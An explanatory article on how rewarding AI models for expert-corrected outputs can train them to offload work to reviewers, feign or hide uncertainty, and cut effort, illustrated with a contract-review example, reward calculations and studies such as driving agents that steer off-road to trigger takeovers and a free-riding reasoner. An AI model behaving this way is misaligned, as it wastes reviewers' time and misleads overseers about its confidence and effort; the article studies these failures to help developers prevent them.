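# Rewarding AI models for expert-corrected outputs: how training can teach them to offload hard cases or hide uncertainty

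## How expert corrections enter training and what the model is paid for

In human-in-the-loop training, a machine-learning system attempts a task, people correct or judge some of its attempts, and the developer uses their input to change the system. Roboticists worked this way before chatbots were common. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained a simulated drone to land and avoid collisions with the help of people who demonstrated the task, took over the controls to prevent a crash, or graded the flight. The plan was for people to step in less as the drone improved.

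Developers now use similar methods on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In one version, an expert corrects the answers that the model marks as uncertain. If the model is rewarded for the corrected answer, it can learn to mark answers it would have got right without help, and to put less work into its first attempts. If marking an answer lowers the reward too much, the model can learn to leave uncertain answers unmarked.

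### One pass through the loop

A firm might have a model draft answers to questions about contracts for a lawyer to check. Contract review is slow and expensive, according to *ContractEval* (2025), a benchmark covering 41 categories of legal risk, so the firm has good reason to use its lawyers' time only where their review changes something.

A client asks what the payment terms are. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), gives a real answer to this question, drawn from a master service agreement. The model's draft makes three assertions: payment depends on the schedule in the statement of services, invoices fall due 45 days after the customer receives them, and an order form may set other terms. The model also outputs a signal of its confidence. Software compares that signal with a cutoff and sends the draft either to the client or to a lawyer's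 queue. Some systems fix the share of cases that people review, rather than the cutoff. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), people received the 20% of transactions on which the model seemed least likely to be right, and 92.5% of those needed correcting.

Suppose the draft goes to the lawyer. She strikes the remark about order forms as irrelevant and adds a missing point, that late payment can lead to suspension of the services. The answer then needs a score. The method of Enguehard and colleagues, who work at the legal-technology firm Robin AI and at Amazon Web Services, splits an answer into single assertions and tags each one. Here the draft has two correct assertions, one irrelevant and one missing. It scores 1 for factual correctness but only 0.67 for relevance, a measure that combines the share of irrelevant material with the share of omissions. The lawyer's version would score 1 on both.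 (Their method only grades answers; the loop around it is an illustration.)

The last step is to update the model, and a single edit can be used for this in several ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. The developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the pair as a comparison in which the edit beats the draft, or measure how much the person changed and apply that amount as a penalty. In that paper, users see every response, so the model does not flag drafts for review. When a flag decides which drafts an expert sees, the model's output also affects which corrections it is trained on, and the editing penalty applies only to drafts it flagged.

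### Policy, reward and credit

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical score, called the reward. The policy is whatever turns a situation into probabilities for the possible actions. In a language model, the network's weights turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The training algorithm lets the policy act, computes the reward, and adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded a high reward more likely. The model is "paid" only in the sense that the reward guides these adjustments.

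Rewards can come from a fixed check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, or from people. Asking a person to grade every output would be too expensive. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. This model then supplies the reward.

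Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem, Zhang (2026) notes that common methods compute one number for a whole attempt, roughly how much better it did than the average, and apply that number to every token. This crude approach is tolerable for a short answer but gets worse as attempts grow to tens of thousands of tokens.

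After an expert correction, the developer scores an answer that the model only partly wrote. Suppose the model's draft says 30 days instead of 45. The model flags the figure, the lawyer fixes it, and the corrected answer gets full marks. If that score is the reward, and it is higher than the average for the model's other attempts, the update makes the model more likely to produce both the flag and the wrong figure.

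A developer can attach reward to four things in a pass through the loop:

- The draft. A lawyer or an automatic scorer grades what the model wrote before anyone touched it.
- The flag. The model gains or loses something for asking, whatever the answer turns out to be.
- The correction. The model earns the score of the lawyer's version, or some part of its improvement over the draft.
- The final result. The model earns the score of whatever reaches the client, which is the lawyer's text on flagged questions and the model's own text on the rest.

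*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of rewarding a model for asking for help. The researchers removed necessary information from programming and database tasks and gave the model a tool for asking a simulated human. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a missing item and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end it earned a further amount equal to the share of missing items it had uncovered. None of this reward depended on whether the finished code worked, yet a 32-billion-parameter model trained on it also completed more tasks. This result is less surprising given that the tasks were designed so that hardly any could be solved without the missing information. In contract work, success depends less on asking, because the model will often be right without it.

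### When a review is worth having

Six quantities are enough to describe the trade-off. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from any law firm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Contract example |
|---|---|---|
| y | score of the draft, before any expert touches it | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| z | score of the correction | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| p | solo success rate: the probability that the draft is right without help | differs by question |
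| q | expected score of the correction | 0.95 |
| C | real review cost: what one review costs the developer, in units of reward | 0.20 |
| c | review charge: what the reward rule deducts from the model for one review | the developer's choice |

The relevance score of 0.67 shows that real grades can fall between 0 and 1. With right-or-wrong scoring, p is the average of y over similar questions.

If nobody reviews the draft, the developer can expect a score of p. With a review the developer expects q but pays C, which leaves q − C. The review is worth having when

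q − C > p, or equivalently q − p > C.

A review is worthwhile only when the expert's expected improvement exceeds the cost of the review. If the expert is right with probability q = 0.95 and a review costs C = 0.20, this holds when the model's own probability of being right, p, is below 0.75. A review raises the expected net score from 0.60 to 0.75 when p is 0.60, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75 when p is 0.90. A lawyer who reviews a hundred questions with p = 0.90 adds about five right answers, at a cost equivalent to twenty right answers.

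To express C in units of reward, the developer has to compare the cost of lawyers' time with the value of a right answer. If a review costs $40 and a right answer is worth $200 more to the firm than a wrong one, C is 0.20. The charge c is a setting in the training code and need not equal C. A developer who never thinks about c has in effect set it to zero.

The rule has been around for years. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a classifier can either predict or hand the case to an expert, and each handover can carry a fixed penalty on top of the penalty for the expert's mistakes. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same rule to language models, and three of its 54 experimental conditions give a threshold of exactly 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos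 DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) starts from the penalty for an error instead. If that penalty is four times the penalty for using a person's attention, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The paper treats the person's judgment as the truth, which amounts to q = 1 and C = 0.25, so the match with the contract example is a coincidence.

A low p does not by itself make a review worthwhile, because some clauses are so badly written that the lawyer struggles too. With p at 0.40 and q at 0.55, the improvement is only 0.15, which is less than the fee, even though the model has good reason to be unsure. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) therefore states that a query is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error on that particular case exceeds the fee.

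In most of this literature, the expert's answer replaces the machine's, but a lawyer who corrects a draft starts from what the model wrote. A good draft may save her time and lower C, but she may miss the errors in a plausible but wrong one, which lowers q. The rule also leaves out the value a correction has if it later serves as training data, which a developer could subtract from C.

The rule is a standard for the developer, and models do not follow it just because someone states the penalty for consulting. In a prompt, You et al. told seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) how accurate the expert was and how many points they would lose by consulting it. At the highest penalty, a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer the model gave alone, yet the models still consulted the expert on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials. After three of the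 models were trained on the decision itself, the points they lost to bad choices fell by 59% to 87%.

### Two kinds of flag

Nobody observes p directly on a single question, so any flag relies on an estimate of it. The simplest flag is the model's stated confidence. In the prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). "Very good chance" covers 70 to 80%, so if the cutoff is 75%, the software can't determine from that phrase alone whether the model's confidence is above or below it.

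Without special training, models are poor at stating their confidence, according to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve this. But a reward that scores each stated confidence in isolation tends to push the numbers toward 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank cases by confidence.

Models can be miscalibrated, either overestimating or underestimating their success, before any reward for review is introduced. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' self-estimates from how often they escalated. The estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, but for two of the models they were too low most of the time. A flag from an overcautious model therefore doesn't prove that training taught it to seek corrections.

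The other kind of flag is disagreement among several sampled answers. The software asks the model the same question ten times, and if seven answers give 45 days and three give 30, the draft goes to the lawyer. *AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method, in which annotators see contradictory outputs from an ensemble as well as low-confidence cases. Disagreement misses any error that the model repeats every time. Its one advantage for a reward designer is that the model never writes the flag, whereas a stated confidence is text that reward can change as easily as any other text. Disagreement is harder to shift on purpose, but reward can probably still affect it, because the samples come from the same policy and a reward that favours review could make them more scattered.

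### Effort and feigned uncertainty

The most concrete measure of a model's "effort" is the length of the reasoning it writes before it answers. Reasoning takes computing time, and developers often reduce the reward for longer reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form, in which a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer receives 0.

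*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the effect of a length penalty on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained on grade-school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token whether or not the answer was correct. After 50 training steps, the average response had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By those averages, the reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 even though the model got fewer answers right. Length penalties do not always have this effect. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes such losses to poor optimisation and reports cuts of more than 70% in length with accuracy above earlier baselines. So a shorter draft is weak evidence of less effort unless its quality has dropped too.

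In the broader sense, effort concerns whether training still pushes the model to write better drafts. Suppose that on flagged questions the reward depends only on the lawyer's version, and that she can repair a poor draft as well as a good one. A better draft then gets no extra reward, so training doesn't push the model toward one. If training also penalizes reasoning, it pushes the model away from better drafts. Some products have a setting called reasoning effort, which the operator chooses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju raised it from minimal to medium for one model. Effort here means what the model does at any given setting as a result of its training.

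"Feigned uncertainty" here means that a model signals more doubt than its success rate warrants, with or without anything like intent. Ordinary training can change how much doubt a model expresses without any such intent, by rewarding some phrasings more than others. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives an example in the opposite direction, where expressing doubt lowered the reward. It examined a reward model of the kind used in training from human feedback, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. Models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without that training showed the reverse pattern.

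In the contract case, a model that reports 60% confidence on questions it gets right 90% of the time is feigning uncertainty in this sense. If its flags send those questions to the lawyer, it is also offloading, because each review costs 0.20 and gains only 0.05. A model that reports 90% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time is hiding its uncertainty. The lawyer never sees those drafts, and four in ten are wrong when they reach the client.

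## Working out what free or rewarded corrections teach

The firm in the contract example does best when its lawyer reviews every draft with less than a 0.75 chance of being right. A reward rule has its own break-even point, which is often different. It is the p at which the model's expected reward is the same whether it flags a draft or submits it to the client without review. Working out how much each expected reward rises when the draft gets better then shows whether the rule still rewards effort.

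Suppose the model gets full credit for corrected answers and no penalty for requesting review. If it has probability p of getting a question right, submitting its own draft earns p on average. Flagging the draft earns the score of the lawyer's version, which averages 0.95 whatever the quality of the draft. Flagging therefore earns more on every question the model gets right less than 95% of the time, and improving a draft raises the expected reward only if the model submits it without flagging.

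The table repeats these steps for four rules, assuming that scoring is right-or-wrong and that the lawyer does equally well with any draft. Here, b is a fixed reward per flag.

| Rule | Reward for submitting | Reward for flagging | Flagging pays when | Gain from a better draft on a flagged case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | p | q − c | p is below q − c (0.95 if reviews are free) | none |
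| Draft credit | p | p − c | never, with any charge; a tie if c = 0 | the full improvement |
| Zero credit for corrected outputs | p | −c | never | none |
| Flat payment for every flag | p | b − c | p is below b − c | none |

Under draft credit, even a charge of 0.01 makes flagging earn less than submitting on every question, because the model is charged for the review and gets no reward for the correction. With no charge, flagging and submitting earn the same reward, so whether the model flags depends on whatever else is in the training. Zero credit discourages flagging more, because a model that flags also gives up the reward it would have earned if the draft was right. Both rules push the model to submit a draft with p = 0.40, which leaves the firm 0.35 worse off than a review would.

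Zero credit makes more sense when wrong answers carry a penalty. Researchers have studied this version as abstention, where the model declines to answer and no expert steps in. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the break-even point for a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt scores 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below 0.5. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, use the general formula, in which a penalty of λ for a wrong answer puts the break-even point at λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 would put it at 0.75, where the contract firm wants it.

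*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives any attempt that ends in abstention a fixed reward of at most 1, which the developer adjusts to control how often the model abstains. A fixed reward of 0.75 would suit the contract firm too, but only on questions where the lawyer can usually fix the draft. On the badly written clause with p = 0.40 and q = 0.55, a flag would still earn 0.75, although the review isn't worth its price. If the reward is added to the draft's own score instead of replacing it, flagging increases the total reward on every question.

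These break-even points show which way a reward pushes a model, but the model may not settle there. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) collects cases in which models missed the threshold. GPT-4o, for instance, abstained on 47% of items when the instructed threshold was 10%. In another experiment, reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to it.

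### Offloading

Under free full credit, the model's break-even point is 0.95 and the firm's is 0.75, so every flag on a question between the two is offloading. At p = 0.85, a review gains 0.10 and costs 0.20, so the firm loses 0.10 on each one while the model's reward rises by 0.10. The firm's loss grows as the model gets better at the question, and it approaches the full 0.20 near p = 0.95, where a review gains almost nothing.

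If the model can flag drafts itself, it can offload honestly, for example by correctly reporting 85% confidence and flagging the draft anyway. If the software instead flags any draft with a stated confidence below 75%, the model has to report a lower number to get the review. Stating 70% when p = 0.85 raises the expected reward from 0.85 to 0.95, so the same reward rule now trains the model to feign uncertainty.

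The break-even point of 0.95 isn't specific to language models. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the basic loss function, without a handover fee, leads an ideally trained classifier to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's own best guess. This is the same rule, p < q, that free full credit produces, and it is correct if the expert's time costs nothing.

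Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, tested a close analogue with a stronger model in the expert's place. They trained small models on competition mathematics and let them call DeepSeek-R1 for help. When a right answer from DeepSeek-R1 earned as much reward as a right answer of their own, the small models learned to call it every time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 98.4% of the time, while two of the small models were right only 56.1% and 51.2% of the time after training without help. The calculation therefore predicts frequent calls, but not a call on every problem, because some problems must have been easy enough for the small models to solve almost without fail. Explaining the remaining calls requires looking at what happens to effort and at how training proceeds from one batch of samples to the next.

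### Lost effort

So far p has been fixed for each question, but in practice it depends partly on how much the model reasons before it answers. Suppose extra reasoning raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, but a length penalty takes 0.05 off the reward. The extra computing time also costs the firm 0.05.

| What the model does | Value to the firm | Reward under free full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Submits without extra reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
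| Submits after extra reasoning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Flags without extra reasoning | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Flags after extra reasoning | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The firm would prefer the model to think harder and work alone, which is worth 0.85 to the firm. But if corrected outputs earn full credit with no penalty for flagging, the model receives a reward of 0.95 for flagging without trying, and the firm gets 0.75.

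This failure is harder to spot than plain offloading. The model that skipped the reasoning has a 50% chance of being right, so its flag is accurate and its draft is worth reviewing. A developer who compares stated confidence with success rates will find nothing wrong. The developer can see the loss only by comparing the draft with the one the model could have written.

This result assumes that the lawyer does equally well with any draft. If a good draft improves her version, some of the reward for effort returns. In this example, effort raises p by 0.4 and the reasoning takes 0.05 off the reward, so effort on a flagged case is worthwhile only if it raises q by more than 0.05, an eighth of the rise in p. Since q is already 0.95, even a draft that removed every error the lawyer would otherwise leave would raise it by only 0.05, just enough to offset the deduction.

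Fang and colleagues report a pattern that is consistent with lost effort but doesn't establish it. Across five sets of mathematics problems, one small model wrote an average of 205 tokens before calling for help and 430 when it worked alone. They interpret the shorter attempts as efficient, with the model stopping early when a problem is beyond it. Their instructions also told the model to stop and ask if it had no solution after six steps, which would shorten these attempts whatever the reward was. Another of their models took nearly five reasoning steps on average before asking, and asked within the first 30 words in only 6 of 1,607 cases, so it had not learned to ask as soon as it saw a problem. The lengths don't show whether it could have solved some of those problems by continuing.

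Pairs of models that share a reward also provide some evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit, among the recurring failures of such systems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planner and a reasoner that took turns on mathematics problems and both received the reward for the final answer. To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much the next step changed. The reasoner's influence fell sharply during training. It often left its turn blank or copied the planner, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.4% despite the training.

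Shared reward was only one cause of the laziness. Zhang and colleagues traced part of it to a term in the training objective that favoured conversations with fewer turns, and removing that term reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. Lazy drafts may therefore have more than one cause, and a developer who changes only who gets the credit may not fix them.

It can also be reasonable for a model to put less effort into cases an expert will handle. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* includes a version of the loss designed to discourage the classifier from fitting examples the expert gets right, so that it can concentrate on those the expert gets wrong. A small classifier can't learn everything, so specialising makes sense if the expert will always be available. The argument is weaker when each review costs 0.20 and the firm hopes to need fewer reviews over time.

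### What a group of eight samples teaches

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt as a whole against the average for a group of attempts at the same question. An attempt's advantage is how far it is above or below that average.

Suppose the model attempts a contract question eight times under free full credit. It flags twice, earning 0.95 each time, the expected score of a correction. It submits the other six times, and two of those answers are right. The rewards add up to 3.9, so the average is 0.4875.

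| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 flagged drafts | 0.95 | +0.4625 |
| 2 right drafts, submitted | 1 | +0.5125 |
| 4 wrong drafts, submitted | 0 | −0.4875 |

A right draft does slightly better than a flag, but the model can't guarantee that a draft it submits is right. The six submissions have an average advantage of −0.154, so the update favours flagging over submitting. It also makes everything the model wrote before the flag more likely, whether or not it was careless.

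The two right drafts do push the model toward submitting instead of flagging, and if training raised its success rate fast enough, submitting would eventually win out. But flagging is easier to learn, because a flag is the same few words every time, while right answers come from many different lines of reasoning. Fang and colleagues likewise observed that their models learned to call for help more easily than they learned to solve problems.

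Rewarding flags also weakens what the model learns from the right drafts. If the two flags had received no reward, the average would have been 0.25 and each right draft would have had an advantage of 0.75 instead of 0.5125. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. When they raised the reward for abstaining on hard questions, accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. They ran each version only once, so the drop could be chance, but rewarding flags lowers the advantage of right drafts in any group scored this way.

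Suppose training has gone on until seven of the eight attempts flag. The one remaining draft has an advantage of 0.044 if it is right and −0.831 if it is wrong. The model would need 19 right drafts for every wrong one for the advantages to cancel out, which is the same 0.95 threshold as before. It also now gets very few chances to practise.

Once the model flags the question in all eight drafts and each earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. Training then gives the model no push back toward solving the question itself, even if it still could. In practice, the lawyer might get one of the eight corrections wrong. The rewards would then differ because of her mistake, and the update would discourage a draft that may have been as good as the others. Fang and colleagues avoid this noise by asking the stronger model once per problem and reusing its answer.

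The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel a carefully chosen difference between rewards. If one attempt in a group of eight earns a reward and the other seven earn nothing, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, the square root of 7, whether it earned 1 or 0.25. Fang and colleagues ran into this problem on Countdown, a number puzzle, where they gave a reward of 1 for a solution and 0.25 for a successful call for help. A model that maximised this reward would ask for help only when its chance of solving the puzzle alone was below 0.25. With standard GRPO, their model ended up asking for help on every puzzle. Their own method subtracts the average reward but skips the division.

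The division can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the abstention rule sets a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, and seven attempts in a group abstain while one answers. A right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, although the penalty should be three times the reward. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the break-even point moves to 0.5. In the contract example, the model would then learn to submit drafts with a chance of being right between 0.5 and 0.75, which the firm wants reviewed.

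A model usually learns its habit of flagging across many questions at once, so training it to flag hard questions can also make it flag easy ones. In Che and colleagues' analysis of this effect for abstention, the training signal on the choice to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should pull the trained model back toward answering, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero as the model stops making penalised mistakes, so the training curve looks like progress.

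This collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average and the questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. If each question had its own setting, training would bring the model close to the correct threshold. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, but Che and colleagues report the same collapse in tests on one with 1.5 billion parameters, which stopped answering questions it could still solve. Free full credit probably carries a similar risk, since submitting everything earns less than flagging everything whenever the average p is below 0.95.

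Fang and colleagues describe another way the habit of asking can reinforce itself. Which problems are solvable depends on the model's current ability. If early batches contain mostly problems it can't solve, asking is its best option, and it rarely attempts the easier problems that come later. It then has few successful attempts to learn from.

### When disagreement triggers the review

Sending a draft to the lawyer when repeated samples disagree does not rule out offloading either.

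Suppose the model favours one reading of a certain payment clause, and that reading is right in 85% of contracts. If all ten samples give that reading, nobody reviews the answer and the average reward is 0.85. If the samples differ, the lawyer reviews the answer, even if no single sample mentions doubt, and the average reward is 0.95.

For the reward to teach this, the trainer has to give all ten samples the score of the final result. Imagine several sets of ten on the same question. Where the favourite reading is wrong, a set that happened to scatter earns 0.95 and a unanimous set earns 0. The update makes the odd answers in the scattered set more likely. Where the favourite reading is right, unanimity earns 1 and scattering earns 0.95, so there is a slight push the other way. Over many contracts the push toward scattering is larger by 0.10 on average:

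0.15 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The developer could prevent this by giving each sample only its own score, so that a wrong answer would earn nothing for causing a review. The developer could also measure disagreement using a separate copy of the model that is kept out of further training, though this measure would become less accurate for the trained model as that model improved.

This is a deduction from the reward rule, and ordinary training may work against it. Pan and colleagues note that GRPO tends to make a model's answers to a given question more consistent, as it settles on whatever earns the most reward. Either way, seven matching answers out of ten may mean something different after training, so a cutoff chosen at the start can stop being suitable.

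### What carries over from economics

Economists have long studied similar arrangements among people as principal–agent problems. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent who knows or does something the principal can't observe. When the principal can't observe how hard the agent tries, economists call this hidden effort. A gatekeeper who can handle a case or refer it to a specialist often has hidden knowledge as well.

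Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a gatekeeper who diagnoses a customer's problem and may try to solve it, with less chance of success the more complex it is. If the firm knows the gatekeeper's ability, it can work out the best referral rate. When only the gatekeeper knows that ability and the complexity of each case, bonuses tied to the referral rate alone do not always produce the best result for the firm, and it may need to add a bonus for the number of customers served. Similarly, training an AI model to flag a target share of cases, such as 20%, is not a complete solution. The AI model can meet the target with poor drafts, and the right share falls as it improves. A developer training a single model over time therefore faces something similar to the firm's problem with gatekeepers of differing ability.

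Experts who lose their fee when they refer a case face a version of the draft-credit problem. In *Strategic Referrals among Experts* (2025), an expert who refers an unsuitable case gives up payment now but gains a reputation that brings in customers later. That incentive is too weak, so some cases stay with experts who aren't the best people to handle them. A model under draft credit gains no reputation by referring a case, and it gets no later benefit unless the developer builds one into the reward.

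Field and experimental evidence supports the idea that people refer more cases when handling them takes more effort. *Gatekeepers at work*, a study of a maternity unit, found that midwives referred more women to specialists when each midwife had more patients. *The Gatekeeper’s Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) tested a simpler version in an online experiment. Participants had limited time and earned 100 points for each request they resolved. After a failed first attempt, they could transfer the request for nothing or make a second attempt that was certain to work. They transferred 68% of these requests when the second attempt took 30 units of time, and 36% when it took 15. The payoffs favoured transferring at 30 units and trying again at 15, so participants responded to the payoffs but still made the less rewarding choice for about a third of these requests.

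A transfer in that experiment earned no points but was attractive because it freed time for other requests. A language model in training usually has no queue, and the nearest equivalent is a length penalty, which reduces the reward for a long attempt more than for a quick flag. Other findings are less likely to carry over. When Hathaway and colleagues added a charge for transfers, people reduced their transfers more than the payoffs justified. This may be specific to people, so a developer would have to test whether a trained model does the same.

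A medical gatekeeper investigating before making a referral is the closest match to a model reasoning before it flags a question. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (Malcomson, 2003) finds that incentive contracts give gatekeepers too little reason to investigate a treatment's cost further when they expect it to exceed the benefit. The gatekeeper can decide on a first impression, much as the model in the effort example can flag a question before thinking it through.

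Developers have some advantages over employers. They can grade a draft before the lawyer corrects it, and they can run the model again on the same question with no help available. A model can't resign, so a developer doesn't have to make the reward high enough to keep it. But gatekeeper models generally assume an agent who works out the best response to a contract, and training can overshoot that response, as it did with the Countdown model.

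The expert's effort is hidden too. In *Contracts for Healthcare Referral Services*, Adida and Bravo study a primary caregiver who can work to prevent referrals and a specialist who can work to prevent failed treatment. If the caregiver only pays a fee for each referral, she puts more effort into prevention than is efficient. Three other schemes, including one with a penalty for failed treatment, can bring her effort to the efficient level. In the contract firm, the lawyer's accuracy of 0.95 depends on how carefully she reads. If she skims because most of the flagged drafts are fine, q falls, and so does the value of a review on the questions that need one.

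## Experiments in which learners exploited an expert's help

By the calculations above, a learner rewarded for an expert's results should bring the expert in too often and stop improving its own work. Researchers saw an extreme case of this in 2021 and 2022 when they trained small neural networks to drive simulated cars. These networks began with no driving skill, unlike a language model that can already read a contract, but the experiments are still the clearest demonstrations of the problem.

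### Steering off the road to be rescued

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a learner to drive a simulated car to a destination through traffic, cones and warning triangles. The expert was a policy they had trained beforehand. At every step, software calculated how likely the expert would have been to choose the learner's action, and substituted the expert's action if that probability was too low. The learner earned reward for progress along the road and 20 points for arriving, even while the expert was driving. Without a limit on takeovers, the learner would get full reward for the expert's driving and no penalty for triggering a takeover.

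The researchers tested the trained car on new scenes with the expert switched off. Their full method, EGPO, limits takeovers, and cars trained with it arrived in 85% of test drives, about as often as the expert (86%). Without the limit, the success rate was zero in all five training runs, and the average total reward per drive fell from 388 to 38. The car had learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. In training this made the expert take over, but in the test the expert was off and the car left the road.

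The reward explains the car's behaviour without any intent to deceive, though Peng and colleagues describe the car as deceiving its guardian. When the car headed for the edge, the guardian took over and collected more reward than the learner could, so training made the car more likely to do so again. According to Peng and colleagues, a learner like this earns high reward as long as the guardian is there, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen no sign of the problem.

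Their remedy charges the learner for takeovers above a set limit. Training maximises

driving reward − charge × (takeovers − limit).

The penalty rises while takeovers exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, but never goes below zero. In the contract example, this would be a review penalty c that the training software keeps adjusting.

The usual method of adjusting the penalty accumulates the excess takeovers so far, so the penalty keeps rising even after the learner has started to improve, and then overshoots. Peng and colleagues used a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, which also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. Without the controller, training was unstable and success fell from 0.85 to 0.67, so even a badly adjusted penalty prevented total failure.

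In another version, the researchers set the driving reward to zero, leaving the takeovers as the only signal. The car still succeeded in 79% of test drives. Avoiding takeovers was almost enough to teach it to drive, because the expert checked every action and stepped in whenever the car took one the expert would rarely take.

### With a person at the wheel

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) replaced the expert policy with a person. The supervisor watched the car while keeping their hands on a steering wheel, and pressed a paddle to take over. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the supervisor drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps.

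With HACO, the software learns to estimate how good each action is without any reward from the simulator. At every takeover, it raises its estimate for what the person did and lowers it for what the car was about to do. The estimates also account for what usually happens next, which in training includes the person's driving. An action that leads the person to rescue the car can therefore get a higher estimate than it would if the car were driving alone.

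HACO counters this with a penalty at the start of each takeover. The penalty ranges from 0, if the car and the person steered and accelerated in the same proportions, to 2, if they did the exact opposite. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed or changed parts of either method and then tested the car without an expert. Returns are comparable only within each study because the two studies used different reward formulas.

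| Study | Version | Test success | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Full method | 0.85 | 388 | 5 |
| | No limit on takeovers | 0.00 | 38 | 5 |
| | Limit, but no PID controller | 0.67 | 339 | 5 |
| | No driving reward | 0.79 | 380 | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Full method | 0.83 | 349 | 3 |
| | No takeover cost | 0.00 | 85 | 1 |
| | Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 23 | 1 |
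| | Person takes over less often, for longer | 0.40 | 220 | 1 |

With no penalty for takeovers, the car again drove straight for the boundary. With a constant penalty of 1, it never moved from its starting point.

Li and colleagues attribute the parked car to people's late reactions. By the time the supervisor takes over, the car may already be correcting its mistake. A constant penalty then punishes the correction as heavily as it would the mistake, so the car can't learn which actions to avoid. The graded penalty does less damage because a correct action resembles what the person does next and is barely penalised.

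The earlier EGPO experiment gives this explanation some support. It also counted every takeover equally, and it worked even with no driving reward. Its expert was software that checked each action before the car carried it out, so the penalty always applied to the action that triggered the takeover. But EGPO also had a limit on takeovers and an adjustable penalty, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

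Each altered version of HACO was trained only once, with one supervisor, because human time was scarce. The result of zero without a takeover penalty is believable because the same thing happened five times with the software expert, but the parked-car result has no similar support. Results also depended on the supervisor's habits, with success falling to about 0.40 when the person took over less often and drove for longer each time. The parked car is still a useful warning for a developer setting a penalty for lawyers' reviews, because it shows that a penalty can suppress the work itself if it is often applied to the wrong action.

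Supervisors usually slowed the car down to get it out of trouble, and cars trained on these corrections also learned to drive slowly and yield often at intersections. A model trained on a lawyer's corrections could similarly learn to apply the caution she reserves for bad drafts to good ones.

### Language models that leave the work to a partner

Among language models, the closest example to the idle learner is the lazy reasoner that Zhang and colleagues observed on mathematics problems. The reasoner and the planner were the same model with different instructions, so the same weights learned to do the work as the planner and avoid it as the reasoner.

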